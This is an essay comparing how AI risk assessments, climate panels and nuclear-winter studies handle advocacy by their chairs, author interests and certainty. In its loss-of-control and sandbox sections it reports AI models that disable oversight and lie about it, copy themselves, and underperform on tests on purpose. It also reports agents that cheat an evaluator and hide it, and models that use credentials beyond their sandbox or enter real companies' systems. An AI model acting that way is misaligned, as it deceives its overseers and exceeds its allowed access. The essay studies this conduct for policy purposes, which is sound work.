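Agreement between the two reports would be much stronger evidence if they were independent. In the earlier illustration, approval by one set of reviewers multiplied the odds that a claim was sound by a little over three. Approval by a second, independent set of equally good reviewers would raise the multiple to about ten, but the multiple would not change if the second set only repeated the first set's judgement. With the UN AI Panel as the second set, the multiple is between three and ten, and closest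 to three where the panel cites the other report.

The best argument for giving the panel more weight is that most of its 40 members had no known part in the other report. They come from more countries than that report's writers, and their fields include children's rights and philosophy as well as computer science. If they had all examined the evidence on loss of control and agreed with Bengio, that would be real confirmation, but the consensus clause makes it impossible to know whether they did. On subjects such as language and human rights, where the panel's wider membership should help most, the 2026 edition offers little for comparison because it left most of those subjects out.

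The European Union's panel could offer a third opinion. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents. But even this panel is not fully separate from the International AI Safety Report, since its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

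## Scientists who lead assessments and also campaign

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs one AI assessment and co-chairs the other, has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. Scientists who have studied a danger for years often feel obliged to warn people about it and to say what should be done. But governments trust an assessment partly because its authors have not taken sides on policy. Carl Sagan and Robert Watson faced this difficulty earlier, and critics used their opinions against them.

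### Carl Sagan and the case for cutting arsenals

In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan estimated that the threshold for causing a nuclear winter was between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads. As long as they kept that many, he argued, a computer fault or a reckless leader could cause a worldwide catastrophe. He therefore wanted to cut the world's arsenals by more than 90%, to below the threshold, so that nobody could cause one. He thought this would still deter an attack, because the superpowers had considered about a thousand warheads a sufficient deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s.

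Cutting 18,000 warheads by 90% leaves 1,800, still within Sagan's range for the threshold. He added that a prudent policy would assume a threshold below 500, which would require a cut of more than 97%. The threshold depended on how much smoke burning cities would produce, which was uncertain.

Even a precise threshold would not have settled the policy, because a government also had to judge whether smaller arsenals would make war more likely, and the TTAPS calculations could not answer that. In March 1985 Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, appeared before Congress to discuss the Pentagon's nuclear winter study, which found no reason to change strategy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would give the study a D, or perhaps a C minus. Perle replied that he had not heard "a word of science"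 from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement".

One of Sagan's complaints was that the study ignored the effects on food production. This was a fair scientific criticism, but Sagan also attacked the administration's missile defence plans at the hearing, so Perle could dismiss everything he said as politics.

Some scientists were just as critical. In January 1986 the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that political responsibility had at times "tainted the objectivity" of scientists, most clearly in nuclear winter research. Emanuel (1986) objected that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, had relied on crude models of the atmosphere, and had published in the popular press before peer review. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to the theory, quotes George Rathjens, also of MIT, as calling nuclear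 winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember.

Rathjens was one of more than thirty people whom Sagan had thanked for discussing the *Foreign Affairs* article or reviewing a draft. Another was the physicist Edward Teller, who later opposed Sagan before Congress. Sagan said that none of them was responsible for his conclusions. A list of distinguished readers doesn't show what they thought of the work.

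*Scientists on nuclear winter*, a 1986 letter to The Christian Science Monitor, defended the research on the grounds that scientists from the American weapons laboratories had taken part in a 1985 workshop that reviewed the SCOPE study. This is a good reply to doubts about SCOPE, but not to Emanuel's complaint about the order of events, because the workshop took place more than a year after Sagan had told the readers of *Parade* about nuclear winter.

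Sagan went to the public first because, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he believed that science alone would not persuade officials who thought a nuclear war could be survived or even won. His fame also protected the research. Three of the five TTAPS authors worked at a NASA centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections, which a less prominent scientist might not have managed.

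Sagan's campaigning led people to judge the work of five scientists by their opinion of him. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who knew all five, said that Sagan had not been a major scientific contributor to the paper. Campaigners had welcomed the findings because they seemed to come from outside the movement. In Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, the coordinator of a campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals said that nobody could dismiss the study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Each time Sagan argued for disarmament, he made the study a little easier to dismiss in that way.

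His opponents also used the science selectively. Scouras and colleagues note that Reagan cited nuclear winter to justify missile defence, while Soviet officials cited it to press the United States to accept their arms control proposals. The researchers found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected either side's nuclear policy.

### How Robert Watson lost the IPCC chair

Robert Watson had a stronger record as an assessor than Sagan because he had coordinated the 1985 ozone assessment and the Ozone Trends Panel. He later worked in the Clinton administration, became chief scientist at the World Bank and chaired the IPCC.

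As IPCC chair, Watson spoke bluntly in public. The Ecologist's *How ExxonMobil had an IPCC chairman fired* quotes him comparing the United States unfavourably with China on climate policy. Early in 2001, soon after George W. Bush took office, the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo about the IPCC. Lewis (2002) reports that the company mentioned Watson's "personal agenda" and asked whether he could be "replaced now at the request of the US". The environmental group NRDC obtained the memo and published it in April 2002 in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move*.

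That month the United States declined to renominate Watson and backed Rajendra Pachauri, India's candidate. Brown (2002) described the election as the first contest for the post since the IPCC began. Britain proposed at the last minute that the two men share the chair, but Pachauri's supporters refused. Watson lost by 76 votes to 49. Most industrialised countries supported him, while Japan and the developing countries joined the United States in voting for Pachauri.

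The memo shows what ExxonMobil wanted but does not prove that the company decided the outcome. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) reports that, according to delegates, the United States had three motives: improving relations with India, appearing to support developing countries and, most importantly, reducing the IPCC's influence in American politics by having a chair who was not American. Developing countries also had their own reason to want one of their scientists in charge, so Watson might have lost even if he had been more discreet.

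Grist claimed that under Watson the IPCC had begun to advocate climate policy more openly instead of only assessing the science. Watson did advocate policy himself, but nobody showed that his views had distorted a report. Governments still approved each summary line by line, so he could not put his opinions into one. In June 2001 a National Research Council committee, answering questions from the Bush White House, broadly agreed with the IPCC's account of the science.

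The United States may have wanted a quieter chair, but within weeks Pachauri, its choice, told Physics Today that the world needed to go "far beyond" the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty the Bush administration had already rejected. According to the IPCC (2002), Watson pledged to support Pachauri. Governments continued to trust Watson with assessments, and in 2016 they elected him to chair the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity.

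### Yoshua Bengio's campaigns and LawZero

Britain knew Bengio's views when it appointed him. Earlier in 2023 he had decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, and he had signed two well-known open letters. He kept signing public appeals after he became chair. The main ones are:

| Date | Appeal | What it asked for | Bengio's assessment role |
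|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI risk | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | None |
| August 2024 | Letter on a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Passing the bill | Chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | Chair of the International AI Safety Report |
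| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | Chair of the International AI Safety Report |

The Future of Life Institute, which SpaceDaily describes as an organisation that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Its newsletter lists signatories of the statement from both ends of American politics, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* called the statement "yet another open letter" for the two scientists.

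The superintelligence statement, which Bengio endorsed, would keep the ban in place until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely, according to the Center for AI Safety. Governments would naturally look to the International AI Safety Report or the UN AI Panel to find out whether scientists had reached that consensus. This puts Bengio in a difficult position, because he would help write the scientific judgement needed to end a ban he has endorsed.

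Bengio also has an institution to support. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world and answer questions truthfully rather than act on its own. LawZero believes the system could be used to oversee other AI systems. It named its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Gates Foundation added a grant that August. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that this grant raised the total from $30 million at the launch to more than $35 million.

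Some of these donors have also put money into AI companies. Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Ahmed alleged similar ties in the Byline Times investigation of the UN AI Panel. But the Future of Life Institute wants to stop the companies' most ambitious work, so LawZero's donors have no common interest that would push Bengio's conclusions in one direction.

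LawZero's own interest is easier to identify, because governments and donors who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to fund research on keeping control. This can matter even if Bengio does not profit personally, and the same question arose about Pachauri and his institute in India. The US National Academies would count LawZero's interests as Bengio's because he helps to run it.

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. He would be unlikely to say this if he only wanted to frighten people. But the solution came from LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, so his optimism warrants as much caution as his warnings.

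Bengio tries to keep his roles apart by saying which one he is speaking in. In an interview about the International AI Safety Report, he gave some of his opinions as an AI researcher and not as the report's chair (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). The British government's original plan for the report excluded policy recommendations, according to Mila. When the UN AI Panel released its July report, co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa stressed that it made no policy recommendations either. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave the political message himself, telling governments "do not wait". Then, out of respect for the panel's independence, he left the co-chairs to answer questions (United Nations).

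The separation between assessing and campaigning was harder to see that September. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on the 21st, carefully stating what nobody yet knew. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, published two days later, described the same incident, called AI "an unprecedented threat" and urged the Council to act now. A diplomat who read the brief and heard the speech that week would have had trouble remembering that only the brief was an assessment.

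Some of the panel's other members wanted a calmer tone. In AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joëlle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should concentrate on separating what they know from what they don't. Her employer, Google DeepMind, has its own reasons to prefer a calmer tone. She may also have been criticizing other people, since AFP's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), another version of the story, mentions a former DeepMind engineer who said it might already be too late to prevent AI from wiping out humanity.

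Some evidence suggests that Bengio's campaigning has not determined what he publishes as chair. The International AI Safety Report's February 2026 edition stated that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, although he had signed the call for a ban four months earlier. But that edition also narrowed its scope to the risks that concern him most. Outsiders cannot tell how much he influenced either choice, because the drafts are not public.

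### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Researchers have tested whether scientists lose people's trust when they take a position. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The post varied between participants, from one that only reported a finding to one that recommended a specific policy. According to Eos, the posts represented six levels of advocacy. One of the researchers describes the study in The Conversation.

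The results, published in 2017, came from a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Wilson's credibility did not fall when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended limits on emissions from coal power plants. It fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

Each of the six groups had only about 200 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust. Participants also read just one post by a stranger, without the accusations of bias that opponents made against Sagan and Watson for years.

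Kotcher also worked on a larger experiment, reported in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), that tested posts about flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather on 2,453 Americans. Recommending a solution made the scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one. Credibility depended in large part on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

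The harm from supporting a political candidate is clearer. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following year Floyd Zhang ran an online experiment with 4,260 responses, telling some participants about the endorsement and giving others unrelated information. Zhang's summary, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, reports that learning of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* and in scientists. The loss was concentrated among Trump supporters, who also became less willing to read *Nature*'s articles on COVID-19. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of the candidates.

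The endorsement did only modest damage to trust in American scientists. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin note in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* that this trust fell much less than trust in the journal. People mostly blamed the journal for taking sides.

In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked about 3,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Respondents rated the politically neutral academics as the most credible. They trusted an academic's research less when the posts were more strongly political, especially if they supported the other side.

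These results fit together if people object more to partisanship than to policy advice. That would help Bengio, because the superintelligence statement has supporters in both American parties. Most of the evidence is American, however. A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, found that about half thought scientists should advocate specific policies. A scientist who does so may therefore divide an international audience.

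None of the experiments tested the chair of an assessment or measured how ministers and diplomats react. Watson's case suggests that the public could keep trusting a scientist whom a hostile government is trying to oust. The American delegates seem to have wanted to remove him because people listened to him.

### For and against separating the roles

Those who favour strict separation start from the limits of science. Prasad, in *Nature-the science journal-endorsed Biden*, argues that science can describe the trade-offs between decisions but cannot tell people which ones to accept. Sagan and Perle, for example, both accepted that nuclear war could devastate the climate, but Sagan concluded that the superpowers should have far fewer weapons and Perle that they needed a more effective deterrent. Sagan's expertise in planetary atmospheres gave him no special authority on weapons policy.

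Keeping assessment separate from campaigning also protects the scientist's judgement, because someone who has publicly demanded a ban would find it embarrassing to report that the danger was smaller than expected. But scientists can have strong opinions without announcing them, and a rule of silence would only make those opinions harder for readers to see.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider preferred to advocate openly. From the 1970s he explained climate change on television, and Weart recounts that some colleagues attacked him because short interviews left out the caveats. In 1989 Schneider told *Discover* magazine that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often quoted the remark without that last sentence.

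Schneider later advised scientists to say which of their statements were expert judgements and which reflected their own values, and to back up brief interviews with longer articles that included the uncertainties. His own conduct is evidence that this can work. He campaigned for action on environmental dangers, yet in 1986 he and Starley Thompson published the calculation that made nuclear winter look much less severe. Outsiders can check whether any scientist who campaigns has ever published a result that weakened their own case.

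Others argue that staying silent also has consequences. According to a commentary from Massey University in New Zealand, when scientists stay out of public debate, interest groups take their place, often with less evidence. If Sagan had kept quiet, the Pentagon would still have argued for more missiles. A scientist who privately expects a disaster but says nothing helps those who benefit from inaction.

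This is a strong argument against silencing scientists in general, but it is weaker for the chair of an assessment, because other experts can sign the letters. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has signed several of the same appeals as Bengio, and he does not decide the wording of an international report. A chair would also have to stay silent only during the appointment. That silence would be a greater loss if nobody else could get the same attention, and few AI researchers besides Hinton can.

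### Rules for chairs and spokespeople

The IPCC had little guidance for its leaders until the InterAcademy Council reviewed the organization in 2010. The Council noted complaints that some leaders had promoted particular climate policies, and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". Kotcher's results suggest that "can only" was too strong. In 2012 the IPCC adopted a communications strategy that sets out who may speak for it. Those spokespeople should keep to the content of its reports and avoid statements that people could take for advocacy. Authors may give their own opinions if they make clear that they are not speaking for the IPCC.

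Rules that ask scientists to say which role they are speaking in take little effort and are worth having, but they depend on the audience noticing the distinction. A headline writer will call Bengio the chair of the International AI Safety Report even when he says he is speaking in another role.

Appointing two chairs helps if they disagree about policy. Watson and Pachauri would have brought different expertise to a shared post, but similar views on whether to cut emissions. The co-chairs of the UN AI Panel had also endorsed the same policy before the panel elected them. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in September 2025, and Bengio signed it. A co-chair who had publicly doubted the need for red lines would have been a better safeguard.

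Disclosure is the easiest measure. Bengio's signatures are public and LawZero publishes a list of its donors, so a reader willing to search can already find most of the relevant information. Each edition of the International AI Safety Report could print it on one page, next to the chair's foreword. Readers could then take his commitments into account, though the text of the report would not change.

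Bengio could recuse himself from passages on technical approaches that compete with LawZero's or on proposals he has publicly endorsed. Excluding him from everything about loss of control would be impractical, because it is the subject he knows best and a large part of why he was appointed.

Taking away the chair's final say over wording would be more effective, because it would limit how much a campaigning chair could change the text. Watson could speak freely about American climate policy but could not add a word to an IPCC summary. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, settles any dispute that its expert panel cannot. The report could keep him as chair and pass unresolved objections to a small group of senior advisers with differing views, who would publish their reasons. That might add a week or two to the schedule, but sceptical readers would no longer have to take his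 fairness on trust.

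## Which procedures AI risk claims meet and which they lack

A chair's opinions matter less when outsiders can check how an assessment reached its findings. The table shows how far outsiders can do this for five assessments. The ozone column covers the atmospheric science panel, because the technology panel worked very differently. The nuclear winter column covers the National Research Council's 1985 assessment. "Not documented" means that the main published accounts do not describe a procedure, though it may exist.

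| Marker | IPCC | Ozone panel | Nuclear winter, 1985 | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules for choosing authors | Met | Not documented | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Authors' interests made public | Partly met | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met | Partly met |
| Outside experts review the draft | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not documented |
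| Review comments and replies published | Met | Not documented | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Industry sources marked | Absent | Partly met | Not documented | Partly met | Absent |
| Fixed meanings for certainty words | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Right to a printed dissent | Met | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met | Absent |
| Government approval of the wording | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
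| Published way to correct errors | Met | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Partly met |

The two AI bodies differ in five rows of the table. The UN chose its panel more openly, through a public call and a vote, while Yoshua Bengio picks the writers of the International AI Safety Report. But well over a hundred people and organisations reviewed the latest edition of that report, while the UN has not named any outsider who reviewed the panel's July report. Review matters more than selection to a reader who wants to know whether a finding is sound, because 40 fairly chosen people can still make the same mistake.

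The AI Safety Report also handles dissent and marks industry sources better than the UN panel does, though imperfectly. The UN panel does better on corrections, because it has promised to keep old versions of its brief listed beside the new ones. This matters more for AI than for the climate, since a finding about AI can go out of date within months even if nobody made a mistake.

### A loss-of-control finding

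In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They considered whether these systems have the capabilities to escape control, whether they tend to use those capabilities against people's wishes, and whether the settings where people deploy them would let them escape.

An IPCC team would rate each part of such a finding separately. The grades below illustrate how the IPCC's evidence-and-agreement grid would apply. Neither the IPCC nor Bengio's team assigned them.

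| Part of the finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the IPCC's grid allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In laboratories, models sometimes deceive overseers or notice that they are being tested | Medium | Probably high | Confidence, or a probability if possible |
| AI agents cannot yet work alone for long enough to escape control | Medium | Probably medium | No explicit rule |
| Models cannot yet copy themselves and resist shutdown in the real world | Limited | Unknown | Cannot be placed |
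| Today's behaviour will develop into loss of control as models improve | Limited | Low | Evidence and agreement terms only |

The evidence on deception comes from several groups. Bengio and colleagues cite five sources, two of them from AI companies, as evidence that models can recognise tests. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done.

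The evidence on self-copying is thinner. The example of a model copying to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code comes from the same study as the example of the disabled oversight system, so a flaw in that study would weaken both rows. The edition's chart of self-replication tests covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and both developers had released newer models by February 2026.

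The agreement column is mostly guesswork, because Bengio and colleagues reported wide agreement on their core findings as a whole but gave no figures for individual findings. The evidence grades are not much firmer, because nobody rated the quality of the studies by a stated method. Bengio and colleagues could not easily have given a probability instead, because they lacked detailed threat modelling (step-by-step accounts of how a loss of control would happen), which they listed among the main gaps in the evidence. They also did not define "immediate", so nobody can say how long the finding applies.

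The Hugging Face breach soon tested it. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its September brief on the breach, Bengio, as co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), it is able to act on that goal, and its environment does not stop it. He said all three had occurred together in a real system. The February edition had considered almost the same three conditions.

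That month Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model guessed credentials and treated them as part of the exercise. This is weaker evidence of a misaligned goal than the OpenAI case, where agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But it shows that the environment, the easiest of the three conditions for a company to control, had failed at more than one developer.

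People stopped the OpenAI agents, so the February finding may have been right when Bengio's team wrote it. Still, if the second row had been labelled "medium confidence, on evidence to December 2025", an official reading about the breach would have known which part of the finding to recheck.

### A developer's rating of its own model

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

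The rating does poorly on authorship because Anthropic built and sells the model, chose the question and ran the tests. No assessment body would let one company fill all those roles, although Anthropic knows the model best.

The new model had some outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Anthropic itself said that the new model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, an admission that is easier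 to believe than the rating because it does not help sales.

A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. A small rate per scenario can also add up. If a model left its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, the chance of at least one breach in 50 independent scenarios would be about 79%. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but the test cannot show how much lower.

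Anthropic had no agreed method to follow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of reactor accidents by breaking each accident into smaller failures and assigning each failure a probability. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI model that people use for almost anything.

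The tests have limits too. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review research showing that small changes to a test's wording can change the result significantly. They also cite the UK institute's view that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. One researcher they discuss, Luca Righetti, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make a model dangerous. Failure is evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could, which is harder to assume if it can recognise the test.

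The rating is therefore the informed opinion of an interested party. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is more useful than the word "low", because another group with access to both models could repeat the comparison.

### An open letter and a survey

Open letters show that some people are worried, but they usually contain little else that readers can check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises a recent example. Three campaigning organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to the leaders of the EU's member states. They argued that capable AI systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents, and urged the EU to enforce its AI rules in full.

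In November, EU officials were still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' breaches had affected the EU. The signatories may well have been right, but they did not have to satisfy reviewers before stating it as fact. Their letter also combined a claim about the danger with a list of policies, so a signature could mean support for either. Russell was a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so his signature is not separate confirmation for anyone who has already counted that report.

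A survey is better evidence of agreement because it also records the people who disagree. It can provide a figure for how many researchers agree, which the loss-of-control finding most obviously lacked. That figure can't replace the underlying evidence, since a thousand researchers may all have based their answers on the same two papers.

A survey's result also depends on who replies. If 40% of a field fears a catastrophe and those people are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, the published figure will be 57%. Before relying on a survey, a minister should ask how the organisers chose the sample and how many people responded. Nobody can make the same check on an open letter, because there is no record of who declined to sign.

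### Do climate procedures suit AI?

It may be unfair to hold AI risk claims to standards that climate scientists developed for a subject that changes more slowly. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows roughly tenfold in a year, and by about 40% during an eight-week round of IPCC review.

AI companies control much of the evidence about AI risk. Anyone can measure air temperature independently, but testing an unreleased model requires its developer's permission. Much AI research is also published without journal review.

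Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body can meet all the demands on an AI assessment, because including more countries slows the work and involving governments in drafting can weaken the text.

The objection is right about the IPCC's timetable and line-by-line approval, but it is much weaker against the other procedures, most of which take little time. Defining "likely" is no harder in a fast-moving field, and a writer can declare a shareholding in an afternoon. A draft needs outside criticism more when no journal has already reviewed its sources.

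### Separate fast and slow reports

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between the UN and a separate international body. The UN would produce broad reports every few years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. The other body, led by independent scientists, would report every year on the risks of the most advanced AI. They suggested the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council as possible hosts for the annual report. The institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD had few poorer countries among its members, and the Science Council had weak funding.

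The UN panel instead reports every year, so there are now two fast assessments and no slow one. Governments have since discussed other new bodies. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

A slow report would be most useful if it checked the fast ones. Perhaps every three years, a group with different members could list the main findings of the annual reports and mark which had held up, which had become outdated and which had been wrong from the start. This would begin to give AI assessments the track record that Goldman thought might be a layperson's best guide. The review would not need secret data, and it could take a year without becoming less useful.

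### Outside evaluators with access

A minister cannot rely on a slow report to judge whether a model due out next month is dangerous. That requires an independent test before release, with more access to the model than the public will have.

Evaluators need to be independent as well as skilled, because a firm that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to judge it leniently. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, held a workshop on this and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

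Writers on AI risk also disagree about who should have to prove what. Righetti wants tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. Their rule is more cautious, but current tests cannot prove that a model is safe, so applying the rule strictly would stop the release of any model it covered.

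Better reporting of the results may be easier. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Wisakanto and others in which assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, then place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions. The bands would serve some of the same purpose as the IPCC's likelihood terms without implying a precision that nobody has. Wisakanto also co-wrote the Jackson paper, so its description of her method as "robust and defensible" is not independent.

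### Review at a conference

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), a co-writer of the International AI Safety Report, argues that the report summarises evidence well but that researchers have no process for working towards agreement. The paper proposes using NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, for this purpose. Climate scientists had to arrange large gatherings specially, whereas AI researchers already hold them every year. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and received over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025.

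He suggests trying a year-round working group, a section of the conference for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys of the researchers before and after. He would begin with technical questions, such as which safety tests to trust and how regulators should decide which models to cover.

Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Others think the field is too divided, since it includes people who expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and people who expect it to be an ordinary technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that opponents can still agree on how to measure something.

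Starting with measurement is sensible. Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus can push extreme possibilities aside, and that AI experts disagree most about these possibilities. A conference that tried to agree on the chance of extinction might have the same trouble the IPCC had with the ice sheets. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks its conflict-of-interest rules for reviewing papers could serve as a template, but a vote on which models governments should regulate would strain those rules much more.

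The surveys are the best part of the proposal. If researchers changed their minds after hearing the arguments, readers would learn which arguments had persuaded people who understood them. The organisers could publish the results within weeks.

### The EU panel's formal alerts

The EU's scientific panel has a power that none of the older assessment bodies has: it can send a regulator a warning that the regulator must deal with by a deadline. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describe how a "qualified alert" works:

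1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the law's stricter rules. The law presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. A majority of all the members, at least 31 if the panel is full, votes to issue the alert and gives its reasons.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. The time does not start until it has all the information it asked for.
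4. The AI Office can demand documents, test the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also close the alert without acting.

The vote shows outsiders the minimum level of agreement on a specific claim, which the UN AI Panel's consensus clause does not. The conflict-of-interest rules are also stricter than those of the other AI bodies. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

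The panel can also seek companies' private evidence. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it approves the request, only that member and two colleagues may see the material, so the other members would have to rely partly on trust in those three when voting on an alert.

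The public may not learn much about the alerts themselves. The regulation's list of what the panel's secretariat must publish includes members' names, declarations and most formal opinions, but does not explicitly mention alerts. The public might never hear of an alert that the AI Office closed without explanation.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no alert. The panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models broke out of containment. It first met in person on 23 November, when members were still deciding the scope of their work on loss of control.

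The AI Act may also have gaps that leave the AI Office without the power to act on an alert. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but developers may not have to report similar incidents in future.

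### Which procedures to add first

The missing procedures differ a great deal in cost. This ranking puts first those that would tell outsiders the most for the least money and delay:

| Rank | Missing procedure | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of contributors who support each main finding | High | An anonymous poll lasting a few days |
| 2 | Fixed meanings for certainty words | High | A page of definitions and some training for writers |
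| 3 | Published declarations of interests | Moderate | Very low where the body already collects them |
| 4 | Public log of errors and outdated findings | Moderate | A web page and part of one person's time |
| 5 | Published replies to the most serious objections | High | Several weeks of staff time |
| 6 | Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models | Very high | New laws or companies' consent, and strict security |
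| 7 | A slow report that checks the fast ones | Moderate at first, then rising | A new group and its funding |
| 8 | Government approval of the wording | Mainly political | Months of negotiation and possible deletions |

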